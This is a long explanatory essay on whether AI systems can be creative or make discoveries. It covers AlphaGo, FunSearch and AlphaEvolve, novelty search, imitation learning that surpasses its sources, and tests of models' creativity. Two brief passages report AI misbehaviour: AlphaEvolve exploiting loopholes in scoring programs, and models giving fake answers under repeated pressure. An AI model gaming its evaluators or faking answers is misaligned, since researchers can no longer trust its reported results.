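*AI Creativity and Discovery* (Sutton, 2026), a recorded talk for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics, begins with an old joke in which a reviewer calls a researcher's work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Sutton thinks this describes generative AI, meaning systems that learn from examples to produce similar things. Such a system makes a series of partly random choices. Choices that follow the training data give good results because people wrote good things, while choices that follow the random numbers give new results, which people call hallucinations when the question is factual. Sutton doesn't mind this limitation in most uses, since nobody wants a summary to add new facts, for example.

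Sutton uses "discovery" to mean a process with three steps: variation (trying many things), evaluation (seeing which work) and selective retention (keeping those). Natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all work this way. A generative model does only the first step. Its pretraining gives it no way to judge its output once it is running, so a good new idea "flickers into existence" and is lost unless somebody notices it. The variation needn't be completely random, and a good scientist's choice of theories isn't. But if she already knew where the answer was, finding it would not be a discovery, so Sutton credits the discovery to whatever part of the search is blind.

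The joke overstates his case. A network that has learned to predict experts' moves in the board game Go also suggests sensible moves in positions nobody has ever played, and neither copying nor chance explains that. And if a good new idea can appear and go unnoticed, then some output was both new and good. The more plausible part of his case is that a system can't build on its good ideas if it can't tell them from its bad ones, and engineers can do something about that problem.

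Sutton thinks they already have. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* lists the systems he considers "capable of true creativity and true discovery". They include AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play board games, AlphaProof, which proves theorems, GT Sophy, which races simulated cars, the programming agent Claude Code, and AlphaFold. His reason is that they have found things both novel and good, with the help of something that pure generative AI lacks. In most of these cases it is easy to see what that is, because a game is won or lost, a proof passes or fails, and a program runs or crashes. He also exempts language models to the extent that developers have added such features to them, which by now covers a large share of the models people use. (Whether reinforcement learning gives those models new abilities is a separate dispute.)

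AlphaFold doesn't fit Sutton's account. Google DeepMind trained it mainly on protein structures that experimenters had already worked out, and it doesn't check its predictions of new structures against the actual proteins. It estimates its confidence in each prediction, but it learned to do that from examples too. So either AlphaFold isn't a discovery system in his sense, or learning from examples can sometimes produce results that are both novel and good.

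Sutton had made a broader case a year earlier in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but doubt that it can go further in most important fields. They distinguish two ways of scoring an AI's suggestions. An expert can read a cake recipe and judge whether it looks promising, or someone can bake the cake and say whether it tastes good. An AI that learns only from the expert's opinion can't find recipes better than the expert can appreciate. An AI that learns from how the cakes taste can, even though a person still does the tasting. They call this second kind of score a grounded reward. AlphaProof, which got its rewards from a program that checks formal proofs, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated about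 100 million more. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that going beyond human knowledge requires AIs "to actually figure things out for themselves".

They also argue from history. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Either could get further only by testing its inherited assumptions against the world. That is a good reason to want grounding, but grounding isn't enough. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't match Newtonian predictions, but they lacked a correct explanation.

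### Move 37

AlphaGo is the best-known case of a machine that learned from people and then did something they would not have done. In March 2016 it won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Professional commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. Google DeepMind (2026) recounts that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

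DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's "policy network" to predict the moves of strong human players, which is behavioural cloning. It then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to make winning moves more likely. Finally, it used games from this self-play to train a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position.

During a match, a search program combined the networks. It explored possible continuations many thousands of times, and at each position along the way it followed the move with the highest total of

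Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the probability the human-trained network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of times the search has tried any move in that position, and c is a constant. Q is the average result of the move's continuations so far, as estimated by the value network and fast simulated games.

A example with made-up numbers shows how AlphaGo can choose a move that people almost never play. Let c be 5, and suppose the search has made 100,000 tries. A move with P = 0.0001 that it hasn't tried yet gets a bonus of about 0.16 from the second term. A popular move with P = 0.3 that it has already tried 60,000 times gets less than 0.01. So unless the popular move has a clearly better Q, the search tries the strange one. Q then matters more with each further try. If the strange move keeps leading to good positions, the search keeps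 going back to it, and AlphaGo plays whichever move it has tried most often. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high value to make up for the low probability that a human would play it.

AlphaGo therefore had all three of Sutton's steps, and imitation was useful in the first. DeepMind found that the network trained on human games guided the search better than the stronger network that had learned from self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. But self-play worked better for judging positions.

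Lee said afterwards, in a remark that Google DeepMind quotes, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He won the fourth game with an unlikely move of his own, the 78th, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. A low probability only means that a move is unusual, and most unusual moves in Go are bad. These two were creative, in the sense of being new and valuable, because they worked. But Lee could explain what he had been trying to do, whereas AlphaGo had only its numbers, and the commentators had to work out for themselves what move 37 was for.

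### Learning without human games

In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, so its ideas could not have come from human players, as AlphaGo's might have. The program was given the rules and began by playing at random. In each position, its search found somewhat better moves than its network alone would have chosen. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, and the improved network then made the search better still.

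After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was playing better than it. Predicting experts' moves and playing well turned out to be different skills. A more general version, AlphaZero, also taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaZero's new strategies changed how people play chess and Go.

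These results show that a system can find new and valuable ideas without human examples, provided it has the rules and a clear result at the end of every game. They don't show that examples are unnecessary elsewhere. Even random play in Go produces a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. But random strings of mathematical symbols almost never prove anything, so AlphaProof had good reason to start with human proofs.

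Self-play also tests a program only in the kinds of position that self-play reaches. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described an opponent they had trained to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, typically by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, yet amateurs could beat the opponent. KataGo's judgement was superhuman in ordinary games, but it failed to see a danger here that a player who understood why surrounded stones die would probably have seen.

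### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Language models made it possible to use the same method outside games. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, searches for computer programs. One of its results concerns cap sets, which are collections of points that contain no line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496 of them.

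The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They left the rule for setting priorities to FunSearch, which improved it in a loop:

1. **Propose.** The prompt shows a language model two earlier versions of the rule, the better one last, and the model writes a new version.
2. **Score.** A computer runs the program with the new rule and counts the points in the resulting cap set. Programs that crash or take too long are out.
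3. **Keep.** The working programs go into a database with their scores. The database has several separate populations, or "islands", so that one early success can't take over everywhere. Every few hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts them with good programs from the others.
4. **Feed back.** The system draws programs from the database, favouring high scores, and puts them into the next prompt.

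The model's weights never change, so everything FunSearch learns during a run is stored in the database. Runs used around a million attempts, and the best run produced a cap set of 512 points. Anyone can check this result with a computer. Each pair of points determines the third point on its line, so the computer has to confirm for each of the 130,816 pairs that the third point is not in the set. This check doesn't depend on the language model, so the result would be just as certain even if nearly all of the model's attempts were wrong.

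FunSearch produces programs, so people could also read what it had found. In one program for a related problem, the researchers noticed that some groups of coordinates were interchangeable. They then searched only for objects with this symmetry, which raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with each added dimension from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2202.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It uses stronger models, edits whole programs instead of one function, and can work with several scores at once. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. Later systems are mostly designed to need fewer attempts. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, improved on AlphaEvolve's answer to a circle-packing problem after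 about 150 attempts.

### Who supplies the evaluator?

In each of these cases, people decided what would count as success. The FunSearch researchers said their method works best when a computer can score candidates quickly, when the score reflects small improvements as well as complete successes, and when people can isolate the part of the program that needs to change. They thought proving theorems fell outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

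Writing a good evaluator is difficult. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, they found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in the scoring programs, so they had to write these programs with great care. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, conclude that much recent progress in AI has come from adding constraints of this kind, and that the understanding in them comes from outside the system. People use constraints too, but they can supply their own because they have taste, which often lets them tell that something works before they can say why. The claim that the understanding comes from outside seems right about FunSearch, but less clearly so about AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and learned for itself what a good position looks like.

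A harder problem is that a new explanation may change what counts as success. In 1596, Johannes Kepler explained why there were exactly six planets by fitting the five regular solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and so on) between the planets' orbits. An evaluator built to his standards would have scored Newton's theory lower because it didn't explain the number of planets. Physicists no longer expect a law of nature to determine that number, because they regard it as an accident of how the solar system formed.

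In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor asks how a machine could know when to change paradigms. Javed, Sutton's former student, answers that it would have to learn from its own experience that another way of looking at things is better, perhaps because the new view generalises further or predicts more. His answer works for Kepler's case. Newton's theory does not explain the number of planets, but it does cover tides, comets and falling apples, so a program that had to predict all of these would have switched to it.

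But a better theory doesn't always predict better at first. Einstein's 1913 draft predicted Mercury's orbit less accurately than Hall's changed exponent did, so a program that kept whichever theory best fitted the orbit would have thrown away the draft that led to general relativity.

### Stanley's case against objectives

The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley thinks this happens with ambitious goals in general. In Budd and Scarfe's summary of his argument, such goals are "deceptive" because some of the stepping stones to them look nothing like the goal. Anyone who judges each step by how close it comes to the goal will discard those stepping stones. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley recommends giving up objectives and looking for novelty instead.

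He and Joel Lehman tested this on simulated robots in a maze. One version of their program kept the robots that finished closest to the exit. The other ignored the exit and kept the robots that finished somewhere new, using the score

novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points of other robots

In a maze with dead ends close to the exit, a search that rewarded robots for novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. A search that rewarded them for getting closer to the exit succeeded in 3, because the robots gathered in the dead ends.

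Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to mislead, however, and novelty also worked partly because the walls left few places to go. When they opened up a maze's outer wall, searching for novelty did badly because robots could wander off to new places for ever. Someone also had to decide to judge novelty by where a robot finished. In 2024, a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind proposed a more general standard, which Budd and Scarfe also describe. An open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer can't yet predict, but that become more predictable as the observer sees more of its earlier work. This rules out random noise, which never becomes more predictable. It also means that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing.

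Stanley's program scores candidates by novelty, so it still follows Sutton's three steps of varying, evaluating and retaining. His argument is therefore an objection to fixed goals but not to those steps. Search with a fixed goal can also succeed. AlphaZero's only goal was to win, and it didn't get stuck, probably because playing an opponent of its own strength gave it problems it could nearly solve. AlphaEvolve combines a fixed goal with some of what Stanley recommends. Its database borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind, including kinds that score poorly overall.

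### An agent that sets its own subproblems

Sutton's answer is a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he explained it at MIT with a video of a baby trying out one toy after another. When the baby hears a toy make a sound, it sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again, without anyone giving it a list of things to try.

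An OaK agent would do the same. It picks out a feature of its experience, such as the sound, and sets itself the subproblem of producing that feature. Solving the subproblem gives it an "option", which is a way of behaving with a condition for stopping. It then learns what tends to happen when it follows the option, and uses this to plan. The agent builds new features out of old ones, so its concepts become more abstract. Javed compares these concepts to the private vocabulary of elite athletes, who distinguish movements that other people don't, sometimes without naming them.

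This would address part of Stanley's worry, because an agent that plays with whatever it notices will collect skills that don't yet bring it closer to its goal. But OaK is still only a plan. It needs a network that never stops learning, and ordinary networks are bad at this. New learning overwrites old, and after long training the network gradually loses its ability to learn. Sutton's group has a partial remedy, continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a little-used unit to small random values to restore some variation. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the overwriting is "totally curable". At MIT he was more cautious and said that the field doesn't yet have reliable continual learning, and that this is the main reason he can't show OaK working on a large scale.

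Sutton also said in the Sequoia Capital interview that no AI system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it, but DeepMind's MuZero did so in 2019 for Go, chess and Atari video games, without being told the rules. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

Even a working OaK agent would choose its subproblems in pursuit of a reward it didn't choose. Sutton doesn't see this as a weakness. He ends his talk by urging people to share their goals with AI scientists, and says that AI will become fully autonomous only when it has an explicit goal. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could adjust the reward as they go. Someone who wants to get fit might have the system combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, and correct the score if the results are disappointing. That would help with badly chosen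 measures, but a person would still make the final judgement.

### Where Sutton and Deutsch part

Sutton and Deutsch agree about more than their opinions of current AI suggest. Both think that knowledge grows when someone makes guesses and gets rid of the bad ones, that evolution works in a similar way, and that copying what people have written is not enough. They also share an intellectual influence. Sutton credits several thinkers for his three steps, including the psychologist Donald Campbell, who set out his "evolutionary epistemology" in an essay on Popper.

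Sutton and Deutsch disagree about whether a system with a fixed goal can be fully creative. Sutton considers a system creative if it varies, evaluates and retains ideas in pursuit of a goal someone gave it, and AlphaGo's move 37 is an example. Deutsch thinks a system that can't question its goal lacks part of creativity, and his complaint about chess engines also applies to AlphaGo. An OaK agent could temporarily stop trying to win and work on a subproblem, but only to get more reward.

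Sutton and Deutsch therefore also mean different things by testing. Sutton means measuring how well something worked. Deutsch includes that in criticism, but he would also reject an idea that has passed every test so far if it is a bad explanation. Hall's exponent would have been a bad explanation even if it had fitted all the planets. Nobody has written an evaluator that can reject ideas for this reason.

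The evidence favours Sutton on whether pursuing a fixed goal can produce new solutions. A program trained to win at Go played a move that surprised the best players in the world, and a search scored by counting points found a cap set that mathematicians had not found. These cases provide little evidence about whether a fixed goal can also lead to explanations, because none of the evaluators required one. The best evidence that it can may still be Deutsch's own history of the human mind, in which natural selection produced people who make explanations. Some of those people decide not to have children, so a machine that came to make explanations in a similar way might also stop pursuing the goal it was trained on.

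## The view that predicting human text is not limited to human ability

Deutsch and Sutton agree that copying what people have written is not enough for discovery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, questions whether language models are copying at all. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues against the common inference that a model trained on internet text can't become more capable than people because people wrote that text. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and assigning probabilities to the next word of everything on the internet. Doing this well can take more ability than the cleverest author has, he says, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it.

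### A product before its factors

His clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Suppose one line reads "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute by hand. A reader who covers the right-hand side has to factor 8,633, and will fail 23 times before reaching 89 if they try the primes in order. The gap in difficulty grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes almost instantly, but factoring one 250-digit product in 2020 took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

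A model that can't factor such a product has to spread its probability over something like 10^122 possible primes, which adds about 280 to its loss. Being able to factor the product would avoid almost all of that loss. So the loss keeps falling as the model gets better at factoring, even after it can factor better than the person who wrote the list.

The same thing happens wherever people write down something they didn't have to work out. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the results section of a scientific paper, where the researchers only had to report what happened. Astronomers in the 1890s likewise only had to observe Mercury crossing the face of the Sun to publish the times, but a model that predicted those times precisely would need to include the 43 arcseconds a century that Newton's theory leaves out. Mercury therefore does affect the loss, through the observations people record. But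 Hall's exponent would also have predicted the crossings, so this kind of training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the model can explain them.

### What training achieves

Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't predict the factors of large numbers. His example is about which abilities the task rewards, and a model may never learn them.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment very close to his example. The researchers trained one model to read multiplications of two primes forwards, with the factors first, and another to read them backwards, with the product first. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss in both directions, because the probability of a whole line doesn't depend on which end you start from:

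P(factors) × P(product | factors) = P(product) × P(factors | product)

The forward model's loss was 22.2 and the backward model's was 30.2. Access to the product reduced the backward model's loss on a factor only from 8.98 to 8.41. This is like narrowing about 7,900 equally likely primes to about 4,500, even though the product leaves only two possible answers. The forward model's loss on multiplication was about 4.55 above the best possible.

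A reply posted under Yudkowsky's essay makes this objection in general terms. It accepts his conclusion that the task has no human ceiling, but denies that we can learn much about a system from the difficulty of the task it attempts. For example, the difficulty of predicting winning lottery numbers reveals little about the intelligence of the people who try. The reply also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that a GPT model's task is harder than being a human. Brains try to predict what the senses will report, and without limits on resources that task is just as hard. For example, the physicists who detected the Higgs boson had to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. The reply attributes the differences between people and language models to their data, how they are built and the amount of computation available to them.

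Another commenter imagines a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has not broken it, so the difficulty of the task is no reason to admire the program.

Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the argument that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He does rebut it, but the critics are right that his rebuttal doesn't show how capable any real model will become.

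Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model to do more than the process that produced its data had to do, provided the extra step is small. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) disputes the view that a model can at best match that process. One of its experiments uses a cellular automaton, a simple rule that turns one row of black and white cells into the next. The researchers hid some of the input cells from a language model and trained it to predict the output. Applying the rule is trivial when every cell is visible, but a model that has to consider every combination of hidden cells faces 8 possibilities when three are hidden and over a billion when thirty are. By the paper's measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power extracts, the model learned more with a few cells hidden than with none. In the other experiment, factoring was evidently too big a step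 for the models. Nobody knows how much human writing poses problems of a size that would help in this way.

### What the output displays

A model may also have learned more than its output shows. If a perfect predictor sees the start of a game between two beginners, it will continue with beginners' moves, including blunders. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he will make, and so can play him convincingly without being as error-prone as he is.

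A perfect predictor would show its superhuman factoring ability if someone gave it the left-hand side of a line from that web page, because the text that follows contains the factors. But if someone asked it for the correct explanation of dark matter, and no page in the training data contained one, the most probable continuation would be the sort of theory that physicists write now. The model could in principle have worked out a better theory and still give it a low probability, because it is trained to predict what people write about dark matter. So the predictor argument is more convincing about abilities that a model might have than about new theories that it would produce.

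Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has raised another worry about output. Each token a model samples may take the text slightly further from anything a person would have written, and the model then predicts later tokens from text that includes its mistakes. If every token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreparable error, a thousand-token answer would be free of them only 37% of the time. However, people also make mistakes while writing and go back to fix them. Coding agents that read error messages and revise their programs do the same, so the errors needn't be irreparable.

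### The simulator view

Yudkowsky's essay ends by denying that GPT models are imitators or simulators. The term "simulators" refers to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, published shortly before ChatGPT was released. Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine how any situation develops, but they are distinct from the people and rocks in it. Similarly, a model determines how any text is likely to continue, but it is distinct from the characters in the text, which Janus calls simulacra and which can be wise, foolish, honest or malicious. On this view, a character's mistake doesn't necessarily reveal a limit of the model, just as a student's wrong exam answer doesn't reveal a limit of the laws of physics.

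This helps explain why the same model can seem brilliant or stupid depending on the prompt. Janus describes a user who told a model to simulate a super-smart version of itself and got the correct answer. It also means a failed test shows only that one character failed. But it makes the view hard to test, because someone can always say a better prompt would have produced a better character.

Janus thinks that what a model can learn is limited by the regularities shared by all the performances in its data, not by the best of those performances. One of the essay's examples is the Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with the score it went on to earn. Users then ask it to continue a high-scoring attempt. In a simple demonstration, it learned to find short routes through a network after training only on random walks. This result depends heavily on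 the labels, though. Someone had to score the attempts, so the system has some of the evaluation that Sutton says imitation lacks.

The two essays disagree less than Yudkowsky's ending suggests. Janus replied to him that a predictor becomes a simulator once you repeatedly sample a token from it and add that token to the text. Another respondent asked the more useful question of whether models do their best thinking in order to predict people or by predicting people. To find out how a news story will turn out, for example, you could ask a model to predict the outcome directly, or to predict what a person would write while thinking it through step by step. If the second works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take.

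### The training objective and the process inside

Psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks people who dismiss AIs as mere next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about having children. According to predictive coding, a prominent theory, the brain also learns by constantly predicting what the senses will report next. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still ends up doing addition.

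Alexander's example from AI is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The model has to track how many characters the line contains and compare this with the usual length. It represents these numbers as positions on curves that wind through a six-dimensional space, and compares them by a kind of rotation. The training text contained plenty of line breaks, but the people who wrote it didn't use this method, so the model can't simply have copied it from them.

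This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a model trained to predict must work by looking up which word usually comes next, but it doesn't show that prediction will produce the process people hope for. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits also developed its own way of predicting, which differed from Newton's. Alexander himself allows that people and AIs may use different algorithms and that some differences could matter.

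### How a copy can beat the people it copies

The economist Cunningham (2023) asked in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* whether human performance is the upper limit for AIs that learn by imitation. One way such an AI can surpass humans, even without exceptional ability of its own, is by learning from many people who make different mistakes.

Suppose chess players in a certain position choose the best move 60% of the time and each of four bad moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly, and samples from them, will also be right 60% of the time. But developers can change how it samples by adjusting a setting called the temperature, T, which replaces each move's probability p with

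p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all moves)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The best move then has a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes its top choice, which here is the best move.

In effect, the players are voting, so the method fails when most of them make the same mistake. If 70% choose the same bad move and 30% find the best one, squaring the probabilities reduces the best move's chance from 30% to about 16% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49)), and always taking the top choice reduces it to zero.

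Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that some such adjustment is necessary in a simple setting where every expert is equally likely to supply each answer. Without it, a model's score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. They tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess, which hosted about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained small transformers to predict the text of the games one character at a time, without giving them the rules or the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

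At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent would normally score about 93%, so the first model was much better than anyone it had learned from. The third model didn't beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' choices vary less, and they did find less variety in positions common enough to measure. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

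The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. On average, lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and blunder in different ways. The model avoided many of the mistakes of the players it was trained on, but it still didn't play like a master. It chose the move Stockfish ranked best only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

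### Pooling what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to factual knowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They made up a large collection of facts about fictional people, places and things, and simulated experts who each knew some of them. When each expert was right about 20% of the facts and the errors were scattered, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts got over 80% of the facts right. On any given fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave a variety of wrong ones.

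The experiments also included non-experts who share misconceptions. A model can still do well in this case if people write more about what they know. In the chess example with a shared mistake, suppose the 30% who know the best move write about the position three times as often as everyone else. Their answer then makes up 90 of every 160 answers in the text, or 56%, so the model's top choice is correct. In the experiments, a model could answer almost every question even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Real people don't always keep to what they know, and a popular myth may well attract more writing than its correction.

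In the hardest test, the model had to give facts that no expert knew. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, neither can say where the company's founder was born, but a model trained on what both know might. A model trained on 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's knowledge, answered 34% of the questions that spanned two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts but had difficulty combining them. When it could write out the intermediate step, its score rose to over 60%. That suggests an answer to the question about the news story, at least for this small model, which did better by writing out a step, as a person might, than by going straight to the answer.

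### Whether this can yield an idea that no source contains

Lowering the temperature only changes the relative probabilities of continuations that a model could already produce, so it can't add new ones. Zhang and colleagues say that their results provide no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't. Many of the chess positions their models faced had never occurred in the training data, so the models had to generalise to play at all. But they gained that ability in training, and lowering the temperature only made them use it more consistently.

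Voting can suppress new ideas. If nine in ten passages in the imagined 1890s archive name Vulcan and the rest give Hall's exponent, squaring the probabilities raises Vulcan's share to almost 99%. A correct theory held by one physicist would disappear in the same way, unless that physicist wrote a lot about it.

Pooling is more promising because it can produce a true statement that nobody has made. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described abnormalities in the same properties of the blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. Hardly anyone had connected the two. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave some support. A model that combined facts across all of medicine as reliably as Abreu and colleagues' best one might find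 many such connections. Boden would call this combinational creativity, and some of the ideas would be new to history.

Einstein also combined what others knew when he applied mathematicians' geometry of curved spaces to gravity. But he then had to find equations that neither the mathematicians nor the physicists had written down, and his first published attempt was wrong. Following a chain of facts that other people have already stated doesn't require this kind of discovery. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which a model would presumably need to make such a discovery. Under Yudkowsky's argument, a predictor could learn it, but the experiments on how imitators beat their sources show only that models can remove scattered errors and combine separate knowledge.

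## Do language models produce anything that was not in their training data?

Language models constantly produce text that is new in a trivial sense, because they can easily write sentences that nobody has written before. It is harder to tell whether they produce new things that are worth having, and how far those things go beyond what people have already written. Outsiders can rarely check directly, because companies seldom publish their training text, and a search for matching words would miss an old idea in new words. Researchers instead compare models with people, or test them on small artificial tasks where all the training data is known.

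### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists use the Divergent Association Task to measure how widely someone's ideas range. Test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program places each word in a space according to the contexts in which people use it, averages the distances between the first seven valid words, and multiplies the result by 100. A list that begins with spoon, justice and glacier scores higher than one that begins with spoon, fork and plate.

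*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Wang, Huang, Shen and Uzzi, 2026) compared responses from 9,198 people with 215,542 responses from language models. Both groups scored about 79 on average, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the models' ranged only from 70 to 85. The best people therefore beat every model. Random samples of 1,000 words from each group contained 577 different words from people and 181 from models. Elaborate prompts didn't help much. A preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that scores fell when models were told to answer as a genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, and that repeated demands for more creativity led them to give fake answers.

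In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to 100,000 people and collected 500 responses from each model. GPT-4 scored higher on average than the people, but the better half of the people averaged higher than any model. Silicon Canals points out that GPT-4's lists were repetitive. About 70% of them contained "microscope" and roughly 60% contained "elephant", whereas the people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. The test only compares words within a list, so a model can score well while giving nearly the same list every time. The test's instructions have also been public since 2021, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

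*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) found that language models outscored the average person by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations in most independent comparisons of divergent thinking. The size of this lead depends partly on the conditions under which people are tested. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, changing people's time limit and instructions removed the AI's lead on best answers, but not on average ones.

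Comparing the variety of GPT-4's answers with the variety of people's answers is somewhat unfair. Five hundred answers from GPT-4 are more like one person's answers on 500 occasions than the answers of 500 people, and one person would also have favourite words. The comparison is more useful for predicting how varied ideas will be when millions of people ask the same model for them. The test provides little evidence about the ability to make discoveries, since a list of unrelated nouns doesn't solve a problem or explain anything.

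### How alike are different models' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models instead of one restores little of the missing variety. They put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of answers, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI began a sentence about phone cases with the same words, "Elevate your iPhone with our".

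In the study's best-known example, 25 models each gave 50 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, the answers formed a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. They collected pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. In a new set of 750 metaphors about time, a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were also 36 rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Many of the rare ones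 came from models that offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

They also object that nobody asked people for metaphors about time, and people might choose rivers too. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did compare models with people on several standard creativity tasks. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that individual chatbots matched or beat people, but different chatbots gave very similar answers. Together with the word counts from the noun test, this makes it fairly likely that models' answers are less varied than people's, even if the original measurements exaggerated the difference.

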